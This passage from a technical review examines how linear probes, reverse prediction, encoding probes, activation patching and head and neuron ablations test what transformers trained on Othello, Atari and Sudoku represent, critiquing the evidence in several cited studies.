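features are enough to decode k latents with a total squared error of at most ε, except with probability δ. Here K limits the size of each feature and R measures how complicated the latents are. With two latents, K = R = 1, an error of 0.01 and a 10% chance of failure, 2,000 features are enough.

The result means that a linear probe can succeed whether the property accounts for most of the variation in the activations or is one of a huge number of things that a linear readout could extract. It doesn't show how many features a particular task needs in practice, and 576 may be too few for some properties.

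Kutluozen and colleagues reserve the term *linear world model* for the first situation. Let z̃ be the latents after rescaling so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. A network's activations f(x) form a linear world model with residual level σ² if

f(x) = W·z̃ + μ + r(x),

where W is a fixed matrix, μ is a constant vector, and r(x) is a remainder uncorrelated with the latents. The average squared length of r(x) must be at most σ² times the variance that the latents contribute. At σ² = 0, the latents determine the activations exactly and linearly. This is a much stricter standard than being decodable, and it always depends on a chosen set of latents.

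### Three tests beyond accuracy

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests that a linear world model with a small remainder should pass. The first, *reverse prediction*, uses linear regression to predict the activations from the latents, the reverse of what a probe does. Its score, reverse R², is the share of the activations' variance that the regression explains. If the remainder is exactly σ² times as large as the part due to the latents, reverse R² is 1/(1 + σ²).

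For example, suppose a network has 100 uncorrelated activations with equal variance, and two of them are the latents. A forward probe predicts both latents perfectly, so forward R² is 1. But the latents explain only 2% of the activations' total variance, so reverse R² is 0.02.

Reverse R² has a ceiling, because r independent latents can explain variance along at most r directions. This ceiling is the share of the activations' variance that lies along their r largest *principal components*, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Dividing reverse R² by this ceiling makes it easier to compare networks.

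*Spectral concentration* measures whether the latents line up with the leading principal components. The researcher keeps the top r components, rescales each to the same variance, and computes reverse R² on the result. The last test, out-of-distribution transfer, checks whether a probe trained on one kind of input works on another.

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried these measures in a simulation with two latents. They passed the latents through 256 fixed random waves and then through a small network with up to 1,024 units per layer. With random weights, the network's forward R² was already close to 1 at a width of about 100, while its reverse R² levelled off near 0.2.

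Training the network to report the latents gave the same perfect forward score, but its reverse R² depended on weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. At width 1,024, reverse R² was 0.99 with a strong penalty and 0.78 without one. The proposed explanation is that reading a latent from a direction with little variance requires large weights, so the penalty pushes the latents onto the leading directions. Two components held 99.6% of the variance in the network trained with the penalty, compared with about 25% in the random network.

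In the simulation, only reverse R² kept a wide gap between the trained and random networks at width 1,024. The random network's spectral concentration rose to 0.71 at that width, and its out-of-distribution score also approached the trained network's.

### What the tests found in vision models

To test real networks, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes in each of two visual styles, one underwater and one set in the Old West. The scenes in both styles depend on the same latents, including 12 for the positions of people and animals. The main network was DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer trained on images without labels.

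| Measure on the drawn scenes | Trained network | Random weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward R² | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² divided by its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |

The positions were easy to decode from the trained network but explained less than a fifth of its variance. Even so, training changed the reverse score much more than the forward score. With a fixed penalty on the probe weights, the forward R² for a network with random weights was 0.33, so an untuned probe would have made the forward gap between the trained and random networks look much bigger.

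Transfer between styles gave similar results. On features averaged over the image, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within one style to 0.65 across styles. With random weights, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The trained network's position directions therefore partly carried over between styles, and training raised the correlation about as much across styles as within one.

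Decoding can improve while reverse prediction gets worse. Between the small and large versions of DINOv3, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. This may be because a larger network represents more things, so any one set of latents accounts for a smaller share of the representation.

The reverse score also has a serious weakness, because a random network that stays close to its input can score highly without learning anything. On the simpler images of dSprites, a collection of plain shapes, DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.61 with random weights and 0.09 after training. The random network's activations varied along only about two directions, which followed simple properties of the images. Changing the numerical coding of the latents also reversed the comparison between trained and random weights for two of the six pairs of network and dataset.

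Kutluozen and colleagues treat the tests as necessary conditions for a linear world model of the chosen latents, so a low score rules out such a model but a high score doesn't establish it. A low score also doesn't mean that the network ignores a property, since later layers can use a direction with little variance. Reverse prediction tests whether a property organises the activations. Kniazev and Fijalkow make this stronger claim about rows, columns and boxes, but neither perfect forward probes nor the angles between them measure how much of the activations those units explain.

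### Encoding probes

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar method, the *encoding probe*. It predicts activations from several sets of features at once, then repeats the regression with one set removed. The increase in unexplained variance measures what that set contributes beyond the others. Ordinary probes can't compare features this way because their scores for identifying speakers and for identifying speech sounds don't measure the same thing.

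Their results on wav2vec2, a transformer trained on speech, show that that comparison can be misleading. Ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy at the best layer, and the speech sound with only 70.3%. But removing the features for speech sounds raised the unexplained variance more than removing speaker identity did, so the property that was easier to decode contributed less to the activations.

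The difference was sharper in a version of the model trained further to identify speakers. Ordinary probes could still recover speech sounds from its top layers with better-than-baseline accuracy. But in those layers, removing speech sounds from the encoding probe barely changed how much variance it explained, while removing speaker identity left nearly all the variance unexplained.

The method can also separate correlated features. Grammar and word choice are correlated, so a probe that predicts grammatical categories may be using the identity of each word. In both speech and text models, removing the grammatical features from the regression raised the unexplained variance even when the word features remained, so the grammatical features explained some variance that the word features did not.

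A larger set of features can appear more important partly because of its size. When Shen and colleagues reduced their word features from 100 dimensions to 25, the features kept on average about 57% of their original contribution. With 10 dimensions, they kept about 29%.

### Comparing cells and units by reverse prediction

The same approach could test the cell and unit descriptions of a Sudoku board against each other by comparing a regression on unit presence and filled cells with one that also includes the cell digits. Removing each set of labels in turn would be misleading. A regression that includes the cell digits can reconstruct the unit labels by adding up the cell-digit labels, so removing the unit labels would make almost no difference even if the network encoded only the units.

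Under a unit code, the first regression explains everything the activations encode about the digits, so adding the cell digits explains nothing more. Under an additive cell code with random directions of equal length, the first regression explains only about 25% of the variance that the cell digits explain when 24 clues are placed at random. Its labels contain about a third of the independent quantities in the cell digits, and those quantities vary less than the rest because a unit can't contain the same digit twice. A measured share close to 100% would support a unit code, and a share close to 25% would support a cell code.

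Both regressions should be scored on held-out boards, because the cell digits add 480 independent quantities, which with 5,120 training boards would appear to explain about 9% of the variance in pure noise. The first regression should also include candidates. They aren't a linear function of unit presence, so if the network encodes them separately, the cell digits could pick up some of that variance and look more important than they are.

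The random groups of nine cells from the previous section could control for the size advantage if they have the same number of independent quantities as the real units.

Pairs of puzzles that differ only by a swap of two digits, like Boards A and B earlier, allow a check without regression. A pure unit code would give both boards identical activations. Under an additive cell code, the swap changes eight of the 729 indicators, while two unrelated boards with 24 clues each differ in about 46. The squared distance between the swapped boards' activations should be about a sixth of the usual squared distance between boards.

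## Intervening on the probe direction

A probe can predict a property perfectly from activations even if the rest of the network never uses that property. To test whether the network uses it, a researcher changes the activations along the probe direction, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the output changes to match the edited property. A change in the output isn't enough by itself, because almost any large edit disturbs a network. For example, if an edit turns a white disc on an Othello board black, some moves become legal and others illegal, and the network's predicted moves should change accordingly.

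### Changing discs in Othello

Li and colleagues tested their Othello network in this way with nonlinear probes. A nonlinear probe has no single direction to push along, so they kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations by repeating the step

x ← x − α · ∂L/∂x.

Here L is the probe's loss for a board on which one tile has changed, and α is the step size. They edited only the last position in the sequence, at a chosen layer and every layer after it. In one of their examples, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's true colour, so a single edit would not have lasted.

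To score an edit, the researchers counted the legal moves on the altered board, N, and took the network's N most probable moves. They counted as errors the illegal moves in that list and the legal moves missing from it. On 1,000 boards that can occur in a real game, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without an edit. Each illegal move in the list displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that at least 94% of the boards had no errors.

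The edits also cut the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. The network can't have memorised moves for these boards, so this is good evidence that it computes legal moves from the encoded tiles.

With linear probes, Nanda and colleagues could make the edit simply by adding a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at each layer. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73. The gradient method left 0.12 and 0.11 errors on the same two tasks, so the simpler edit worked at least as well. Subtracting the direction for "this tile has just flipped" had a weaker effect, reducing errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

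These edits worked only when they covered enough layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may still use information written before the edit, or may counteract the edit.

They also found that, late in the game, the network often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one at which the probes could read the full board. Editing the encoded board still worked at that point, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. The network may therefore use the encoded board along with some other way of finding legal moves.

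### Side effects of an edit

Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a similar network on five million random games and looked for edits that fail. Adding a direction at layer 4 alone often produced nearly perfect predictions. In one failed case, the edit was meant to turn the disc on A1 from white to black. This should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the network gave the legal move B4 a low probability. According to the probes, the edit had also flipped the neighbouring disc on B2 in the network's internal board, because the probe directions for A1 and B2 overlap.

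Baldwin could not tell whether the network encodes the two tiles along overlapping directions or whether the A1 probe had learned to use B2 as a clue. The overlaps between Sudoku probe directions are ambiguous in the same way.

Another of Baldwin's edits replaced the entire activation vector. It set the desired probe output for every tile, then used the pseudoinverse of the probes' weight matrix to compute a vector that would produce those outputs. This discards anything in the activations that the board probes don't capture. In about 28,000 trials, the method worked best at layers 4 and 5, although the probes were most accurate at layer 6. The network mostly rebuilt the true board from the moves after edits at earlier layers, and it lacked other information needed to predict moves after edits at later layers.

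A probe can also be accurate when pushing along its direction gives poor control over the network's output. Baldwin trained another network on games in which each player favoured one corner of the board. Probes identified the corner with 99% accuracy, compared with 93% for a network trained on unbiased games. Pushing along the corner direction could change the network's first choice, but the move it had previously favoured still ranked above the other legal moves. The push also immediately distorted the board readings, and a stronger push made the network give similar probabilities to all moves, legal or illegal.

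### Pushing an Atari simulator

Zhang ran a simpler test on IRIS, a transformer that simulates Atari games. Zhang added multiples of a probe direction to the layer 5 activations and used KL divergence to measure how much the next-token probabilities changed. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The size of the added vector had a correlation of 0.97 with the KL divergence for the ball's horizontal and vertical positions and the paddle's position. Zhang concluded that the network uses these directions.

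This correlation is much weaker evidence than it seems. For a small push in any direction, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the push size. If the push sizes are evenly spaced from zero, the correlation between push size and its square is also 0.97. A random direction would therefore probably give a similar figure, but Zhang does not report the correlation for one. KL divergence also doesn't measure whether the simulated ball moved the right way.

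A push of size 40 changed the network's output much more along the direction for the paddle's position (KL divergence 0.033) than along the direction for the ball's (0.002). Zhang suggests that the network relies more on the paddle's position, but calls an edit along a single direction coarse.

### The Sudoku patch, step by step

Kniazev and Fijalkow tested unit presence with activation patching, which replaces part of the activations in one run with values from another. They paired each of 300 boards, taken at the [clues_end] token, with the next step in its trace, which places a digit in a cell.

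Suppose the next step puts 9 in R3C5. Before it, the model's top prediction is the placement "9 in R3C5". The patch uses three probe directions, for a 9 in row 3, in column 5 and in the top middle box. Let x₁ be the residual stream before the placement and x₂ the residual stream after it, both from the same layer. If ŵ is a probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the patched vector is

x′ = x₁ + Σ (ŵ·x₂ − ŵ·x₁) ŵ,

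with one term in the sum for each of the three units. For example, if x₁ has a reading of −3 along the row direction and x₂ has a reading of 4, the patch adds 7 times that direction. The remaining layers then run on x′. If the model uses unit presence, it should now treat 9 as illegal in R3C5.

The formula copies the three readings exactly only if the directions are at right angles to each other. If each pair has a cosine of 0.1 and all three readings need to rise by the same amount, each rises 20% too much. The researcher can avoid this by solving for the three added amounts simultaneously.

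The target placement had a mean logit of 16.8 before patching. The table gives the results under the study's own layer labels.

| Layer label | Mean drop in target logit | Top prediction changed | New top prediction legal on the original board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | 14.0 | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| L1 | 8.7 | 95.3% | 69.0% |
| L2 | 15.1 | 99.3% | 72.3% |
| L3 | 23.7 | 99.3% | 76.3% |
| L4 | 24.8 | 99.7% | 72.7% |
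| L5 | 22.1 | 99.7% | 65.0% |
| L6 | 21.8 | 99.7% | 59.7% |
| L7 | 19.2 | 99.3% | 60.7% |

At L4, the mean logit fell to −7.9 and the top prediction changed on 299 of the 300 boards. Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the model uses the unit directions. They also take the share of legal predictions at L3 and L4 as a sign that the patched state stays coherent.

Kniazev's earlier blog post describes a smaller experiment that edits one unit at a time. On one board, 8 in R2C6 was the only naked single, and the model gave it a probability of almost 1. After Kniazev subtracted the direction for row 2 and digit 8 at layer 4, the model gave 8 a tiny probability and shifted the rest to other digits in the same cell. Kniazev suggests that one mechanism chooses the cell and another chooses the digit.

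The result of this edit makes sense only if the probe direction points towards "8 is still a candidate in this row". The post describes its unit probes as candidate probes, but it also describes the probes as predicting that a digit is present. Under that second description, subtracting the direction should make 8 look absent from row 2, which would leave it legal in R2C6. The later patch avoids this problem because it copies readings from a real board.

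R2C6 also has no right answer once the edit rules out 8, because every other digit was already illegal there. The 300-board patch has the same problem whenever its target is a naked single. In Othello, by contrast, the edited board has its own set of legal moves, so the test can check what the network predicts as well as what it stops predicting.

### Why the changed predictions prove little

The patch changed the top prediction on at least 95% of boards at every layer. But Kniazev and Fijalkow say the unit-level representation is absent from layers 1 to 3. If the patch changes the prediction almost as often in layers that don't represent unit presence, the 99.7% rate at layer 4 is poor evidence that the patch works by editing unit presence.

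The word "absent" may be too strong. The early probes fail to transfer to later layers, but early layers could still carry part of the information, and the patch could act on that part. We can't tell from the changed-prediction rate whether the early layers carry part of the information or none of it.

The study's text numbers the layers 1 to 8, but its patching table numbers them L0 to L7. If L0 means the output of layer 1, then L3 means layer 4, and the logit drop jumps from 15.1 to 23.7 at the same layer where the probes become accurate. This would be some evidence for the unit account, but a longer edit at that layer could also cause the jump, and the study does not report edit lengths.

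If L0 instead means the embedding, before any layer has run, the [clues_end] vector can't yet contain the clues' digits. A large effect at L0 would then be unrelated to reading the board.

Some of the early effect may come from the run that supplies x₂. The study doesn't specify where it recorded x₂, but the natural place is the new placement's token. In that case, x₂ starts as the vector for "9 in R3C5", whereas x₁ starts as the vector for [clues_end]. The patch could therefore carry over information that this placement has just happened. Training traces never repeat a placement immediately, so the model would have learned not to predict it next.

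A better source for x₂ would be the same puzzle with 9 in R3C5 added to the clues, again recorded at [clues_end]. The two runs would then end with the same token and differ only in that clue.

The top prediction may also be easy to change. When a board has several naked singles, the model has learned to spread probability across them, so a small push can put another one first. The drop in the target's logit is more informative, but probabilities depend only on differences between logits, and the study doesn't report the average change in the other logits. It also doesn't report how far the target's logit falls when the 9 is really on the board.

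The share of legal predictions has similar weaknesses. It is far above the roughly 28% expected from random placements, so the patch doesn't make the model's predictions random. But it is about as high at L0 as at L4, and it falls to about 60% at the last two layers. The study also checks legality on the original board, although the patch is meant to make the model act on an altered one.

Kniazev and Fijalkow report no patch along random or unrelated directions, so readers can't tell how much of the effect comes from the chosen units and how much any edit of the same length would produce. They acknowledge that the causal evidence for the directions they study relies on a single patching protocol.

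### A patch can change the logits directly

An edit to the residual stream can affect the output without any later layer reading it. If an edit Δx survives to the end, it directly changes the logit for placement t by about

u_t · Δx / scale,

where u_t is the placement's output vector in the unembedding and "scale" is the factor by which the model divides the final stream.

This matters in Sudoku because output vectors for placements of the same digit in the same unit point partly the same way. Kniazev's earlier blog post gives these average cosines:

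| What two placements share | Cosine of their output vectors |
| --- | --- |
| Row and digit | 0.20 |
| Column and digit | 0.20 |
| Box and digit | 0.07 |
| Row, box and digit | 0.36 |
| Column, box and digit | 0.38 |
| Cell, with different digits | 0.22 |
| No unit and different digits | About 0 |

Suppose the direction for "row 3 has a 9" points partly opposite to the component shared by the output vectors for placing a 9 in row 3. Adding this direction late in the network will then lower the logits of all those placements, even if no attention head or neuron responds to it. This would tell us something about how the model organises its output, but it would not show that later layers use the presence of a 9 in row 3 to work out the next move.

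If L7 means the output of the last layer, no layer runs after the patch, so the whole drop of 19.2 at L7 must be direct. That would be more than three-quarters of the peak drop. If L7 means the output of the layer before, one layer still runs after the patch. Either way, the formula makes it easy to calculate the direct part and report it separately.

### A sharper test for unit presence

A better test would edit the activations for one unit, such as a row, and check every placement logit. Writing "9 is in row 3" into the activations should lower the logit for 9 in every empty cell of row 3 where 9 was a candidate. It should not change the logits for 9 in other rows, and it should change the logits for other digits only where the edit creates a new forced move.

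This pattern can help distinguish a unit code from an additive cell code. Suppose the placement directions in the cell code have equal length and are at right angles to each other. The probe direction for "row 3 has a 9" is then the sum of nine cell directions, and editing along it adds one-ninth of a 9 to each cell in the row. The total for the row rises by 1, but the total for each column also rises by 1/9, and the total for each of the top three boxes rises by 1/3.

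If the effect on a placement's logit is proportional to the combined change in its row, column and box, the edit should have these relative effects on the digit 9:

| Empty cells | Unit code | Additive cell code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Rows 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Rows 4 to 9 | 0 | 0.08 |

A network may respond less evenly than this, for example if its neurons have thresholds. Spillover into rows 1 and 2 would still be a reason to doubt a pure unit code.

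The row edit should also lower 9 in row 3 more than a cell-level edit of the same length, such as one along the probe direction for "R3C2 holds 9". In a unit code with perpendicular directions, the cell edit would split its length among row 3, column 2 and the top left box, so the row edit would lower 9 about 1.7 times as much in the row 3 cells outside that box. But the row edit would also have the larger effect under an additive cell code, by a factor of about 4.3, because it pushes all nine cells at once. A smaller effect from the row edit would therefore count against the unit account, but a larger one would not settle which code the network uses.

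A real board can't gain a 9 in row 3 without also gaining one in a column and a box, so editing only the row reading corresponds to an impossible board. The researcher can avoid this by starting with a board that has a 9 at R2C5 and none in row 3, then editing the activations as if the 9 had moved down one cell. This lowers the reading for row 2 and raises the reading for row 3, while the column and box readings stay the same. The model should then be less likely to place a 9 in row 3 and more likely to place one in the empty cells of row 2 where it is now legal.

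Some boards allow a stronger check. Suppose R3C8 is empty and its candidates are 4 and 9. Moving the 9 to row 3 leaves only 4, which makes R3C8 a naked single, so the model should become more likely to place a 4 there. A direct effect on the output vectors for 9 can't easily explain a rise in 4. To produce that rise, the later layers would have to combine the edited row with the cell's other constraints. This is the closest Sudoku equivalent of an Othello edit that makes a new move legal.

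The researcher can also use the full list of logits to count how often an edit makes the model break the rules. *One Model, Two Roles* (2026) reports a similar count for another Sudoku transformer, which uses the same weights in two roles, labelled L and H. The study disrupts attention on 1,000 puzzles and counts rule violations per wrong cell, because a wrong digit can still be consistent with its row, column and box. Disrupting attention in the L role increased the number of violations per error, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

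### Patches that work for the wrong reason

A patch can produce exactly the expected output and still be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units. It receives a number x, sets its hidden activations to (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

Only the third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit also contains x, but its output weight is 0. The second unit could affect the output, but it is always 0.

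Now we patch a run with input 1 from a run with input 5, along a direction that weights the first two units equally. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 4 + 1 = 5. The output matches the new input, even though the patch did not change the third unit. The patch used the difference in the first unit between the two runs to activate the second unit.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In their task, John gives something to Mary, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Mary" instead of "John". They measured how much a patch reduced the difference between the two names' logits. Patching one direction in the layer 8 MLP reduced it by 46.7%, but patching the whole MLP didn't reduce it at all.

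They then removed the part of that direction that can't affect the MLP's output because the output weights map it to zero. Removing this part shouldn't matter if the model uses the direction, but the reduction fell to 13.5%. In a similar test on a direction in the residual stream, the reduction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A figure above 100% means that the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one on average.

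Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden units can make the illusory direction play the role of the real one, which gives the first objection some force. But they add that in the language model such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. The removal test is worth running whichever side is right about the word "illusion", because it can reveal a patch that relies on a part of the activations that normally has no effect.

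The Sudoku patch is less exposed to this problem. It acts on the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to it. It also uses directions from probes trained to read the board, whereas the misleading direction in GPT-2 came from a search for a direction that would change the output.

A probe direction is a filter, which can differ from the property's pattern, so editing activations along it can change more than the property. In the earlier example, with activations x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, the filter was (1, −1) and the pattern was (1, 0). Changing the activations by (2, 0), along the pattern, raises the signal s by 2 and leaves the noise n alone. Changing them by (1, −1), along the filter, also raises s by 2 but lowers n by 1, which could itself affect the output. Running both edits would show whether they affect the output differently.

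### Completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) assesses whether edits are *complete*, meaning they fully change the target property, and *selective*, meaning they leave other properties alone. All the leading methods it compared showed a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks use "selectivity" in a different sense.

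Edits that set a property to a different value were more complete and more reliable than edits that only removed the property. The most reliable edits also affected the language model's behaviour most consistently. The Sudoku patch inserts a value from another board, so it is the kind of edit that performed better.

In Sudoku, the researcher can test whether an edit changes the intended constraints and leaves the others alone by training a second set of unit-presence probes on different boards. A second set is needed because the original probes are bound to respond to an edit built from their own weights. After the patch for 9 in R3C5, the three target probes in the second set should switch from absent to present, and the other 240 should give the same answers as before. Reading these probes at later layers would also show whether the model undoes the edit.

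An edit and its control should also be the same size. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a language model's activations into thousands of features and removed equally large groups of them. Removing features that ranked highly both for a truth probe and for their influence on the model's answer flipped that answer between true and false in 10.5% of cases, averaged over five runs. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped it in 5.9%, and removing random features flipped it in 1.0%. Every output remained a valid "True" or "False", so the flips did not come from a general breakdown.

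Random directions alone are too weak a control in the Sudoku model. In 576 dimensions, an edit along a random direction typically changes the reading along any given probe direction by only 1/24 of the edit's length. The probe direction for an unrelated unit, or for another digit in the same unit, is a better comparison because the model probably represents that information too.

### Checklist for an intervention

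- Use the rules to work out in advance which logits should rise, fall or stay the same.
- Include boards on which the edit makes a new move correct, since general damage to the network is unlikely to produce that move.
- Make the same change on a real board and compare the effect with that of the edit.
- Record both runs at the same kind of token.
- Repeat the edit with random directions, unrelated units, other digits in the same unit and single cells, keeping the length of the edit fixed.
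- Repeat it at layers where the probe fails, and explain any effect that remains.
- Calculate how much of the change comes directly through the output vectors.
- Compare edits along the probe's filter and its pattern.
- Use separately trained probes to check that the target property changed, that other properties did not, and that later layers didn't undo the edit.
- Vary the strength of the edit and report illegal or incoherent outputs at each strength.
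- Report the length of the edit at each layer, and specify whether layer 0 means the embedding or the first layer's output.

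## Tracing constraint units through attention heads and neurons

A probe's score depends partly on how researchers trained the probe, but attention heads and neurons are parts of the network, so researchers can study them without training a classifier. They can record which clues a head attends to, calculate how its output changes the logits, and remove it to see which predictions change. They still have to choose which properties of the board to use as labels when they analyze a head or neuron, and that choice affects what they find.

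### Heads that attend to boxes, bands and stacks

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow recorded where each head attends from the [clues_end] token on 6,400 puzzles and averaged the weights for each cell of the grid. Many heads in the middle layers attend mostly to one box, one band (three boxes side by side) or one stack (three boxes one above another). Some heads cover a whole band but favour one of its boxes, and several heads may cover the same region.

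Kniazev and Fijalkow used direct logit attribution to find out what these heads write. This method multiplies a head's output by the unembedding vectors to get the head's direct effect on each placement's logit.

The main example is a head that attends to a stack. When a digit is already in one of the stack's three columns, the head lowers that digit's logit in every cell of the column and slightly raises it in the other two columns. When a digit is absent from a column, the head raises its logit there. Heads that attend to rows, boxes and bands follow the same pattern. The slight rise in the other two columns may come from averaging, since at this stage a given digit is absent from about 70% of columns.

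No token represents an absent digit, so the head can't read absence directly. But each placement it reads might add a vector that lowers the score of the placed digit throughout its column and slightly raises the scores of the other eight. The sum of these vectors would then lower the scores of digits present in the column and raise those of absent digits. One head could do this for three columns at once. This would be the same addition over cells that converts cell digits into the presence of digits in a unit, though the study doesn't check whether the heads work this way.

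### What happens without a head

Kniazev and Fijalkow then ablated three of these heads, one at a time. They replaced the head's output at [clues_end] with its average over 1,280 held-out puzzles and measured the logits of illegal placements that would repeat a digit in the head's own region. As a control, they measured the logits of illegal placements in a region of the same type that the head doesn't specialise in.

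| Head | Region | Change in own region | Change in control region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

A rise of 0.94 in its logit makes an illegal placement about 2.6 times as probable relative to a placement whose logit is unchanged, and a rise of 1.69 makes it about 5.4 times as probable. The standard errors are at most 0.005, so the difference between the regions is not noise.

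The control shows that each head's effect is local, but the table doesn't show that the effect depends on the digit. A head that lowered every placement in its region, legal or not, could produce the same numbers. The logit attribution suggests that the digit does matter. Reporting the change for legal placements would settle the question, since those should fall when the head is removed. Kniazev and Fijalkow also don't report whether the model made more illegal moves after an ablation. The three heads are a small sample of the model's 64, and they were picked because they were specialised.

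Two of the three heads cover three rows or three columns, so the match between heads and single constraint units is loose. A stack contains three complete columns and three complete boxes, so an attention map can't show whether a head enforces the columns or the boxes. The stack head's output is more informative because its effect follows columns. But the averages combine boards where the digit is in different rows, which could hide an additional effect on the digit's own box. Some heads probably have to cover more than one unit, because layers 4 to 6 have only 24 heads for 27 units.

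Kniazev and Fijalkow describe the heads as constraint checkers that operate on a residual stream already organised by units. This goes a little beyond their evidence, because the heads read the residual stream at the clue tokens, whereas the unit-presence probes tested only [clues_end] and later tokens. Logit attribution also doesn't show that the heads write the unit-presence directions that the probes found. Ablating the layer 4 head and rerunning the unit-presence probes would test this directly. If the head helps to build the unit code, probe accuracy should fall most for columns 4 to 6. The timing is at least consistent with this role, since the probes first become accurate at layer 4.

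### Neurons that detect naked singles

Kniazev and Fijalkow used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream, just before the last MLP to see what the model would have predicted without that MLP. They collected 1,073,757 naked singles from 487,725 board states and ranked the nine digits for each of these cells. The correct digit already ranked first in 98.77% of them. The earlier layers had therefore nearly always found the right digit, but the model still had to choose which cell to fill.

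They then searched the last MLP for neurons linked to particular cells. For each of the 81 × 3,456 = 279,936 pairs of a cell and a neuron, they computed the neuron's average activation when the cell had exactly one candidate and subtracted its highest average for any other number of candidates. Most of the differences were close to zero, but a small, separate group was higher. A cutoff of 3.0 selected 91 neurons, which cover the whole grid, with one neuron for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other ten.

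Multiplying these neurons' output vectors by the unembedding gave an average boost of +3.00 to all nine digits of the neuron's own cell. The boost varied little between digits, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the effect on other cells was close to zero. An equal boost of 3 makes placements in that cell about 20 times as probable relative to placements elsewhere, without changing which digit is most probable within the cell.

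Kniazev and Fijalkow took 1,000 held-out states with two naked singles and ablated the neuron or neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill, using the other naked single as a control. The logit for the correct placement fell by 11.4, while the logit for the other naked single rose by 0.66. General damage to the network would probably have lowered both, so this is the best-controlled intervention in the study.

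The neurons' boost of 3.00 is probably per unit of activation, because the study calculates it from the neuron's output vector alone, although it describes the figure as the effect of a neuron that fires. This would explain why the drop of 11.4 is so much larger than the boost. An activation of 3.8 would account for the whole drop, and an activation of that size is plausible given the cutoff of 3.0.

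The probability of the ablated placement fell by 0.585 on average. Kniazev and Fijalkow say that the model normally splits its probability roughly evenly between the two naked singles. But a placement can't lose more probability than it had, so the split must have been at least as uneven as 59 to 41 on average.

### Why the neurons need help from earlier layers

A neuron can't detect a naked single directly from an additive code, whether the code is organised by cells or by units. Suppose that R1C1 is empty, that other clues rule out the digits 1 to 6 there, and that 9 is still possible. Whether 7 and 8 are possible depends on two more clues, one in the same row and one in the same column:

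| Digit in R1C5 | Digit in R5C1 | Candidates for R1C1 | Naked single? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 8 | 9 | Yes |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | Yes |
| 7 | 7 | 8, 9 | No |
| 8 | 8 | 7, 9 | No |

If each placement adds its own vector to the activations, this is the same XOR problem as with Othello's disc colours. The first two boards have the same average activations as the last two, so a neuron's weighted sum can't be above a threshold on both of the first two and below it on both of the others. (This ignores the rescaling that the model applies before the MLP, which is unlikely to make much difference.)

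Some earlier part of the network must therefore do a nonlinear step. The obvious guess is that this step works out whether each digit is still possible in the cell, so that a neuron could then count the possible digits. The naked-single neurons are evidence of such a step, although the study doesn't identify the components responsible. The candidate probes' perfect results don't add to this evidence, because a linear probe can get the same answers from unit presence alone.

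### From cells to units and back

Each naked-single neuron responds to the state of one cell and promotes placements in that cell. This is unsurprising, since every output token names a cell and the network has to convert information about units back into information about cells before it can output a move. The input tokens also name cells, and the model seems to start with separate placements, combine them into facts about units by the middle layers, and use these facts to determine which cell can be filled.

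The evidence that the Sudoku model represents the board by units concerns its middle layers. In the last layer, the clearest structure is a set of detectors for individual cells, so it would be wrong to say that the model represents units instead of cells. Each detector responds to whether its cell has only one candidate left, not to which digit the cell holds.

Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that they don't fully explain how the heads select which clues to attend to. They also trace only naked singles. Finding a hidden single requires comparing the cells of a whole unit, so any neurons that handle hidden singles might be organised by unit, even in the last layer.

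### Attention in recurrent Sudoku transformers

An older Sudoku network divides rows, columns and boxes more neatly among its heads. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer*, used one token per cell and applied the same attention block 32 times, updating all 81 cells each time. They trained it on pairs of puzzles and solutions without telling it which cells share a row, column or box. In the attention maps, each cell still attended to the others in its three units. With three or four heads, the network used different heads for rows, columns and boxes. With one or two, the patterns merged.

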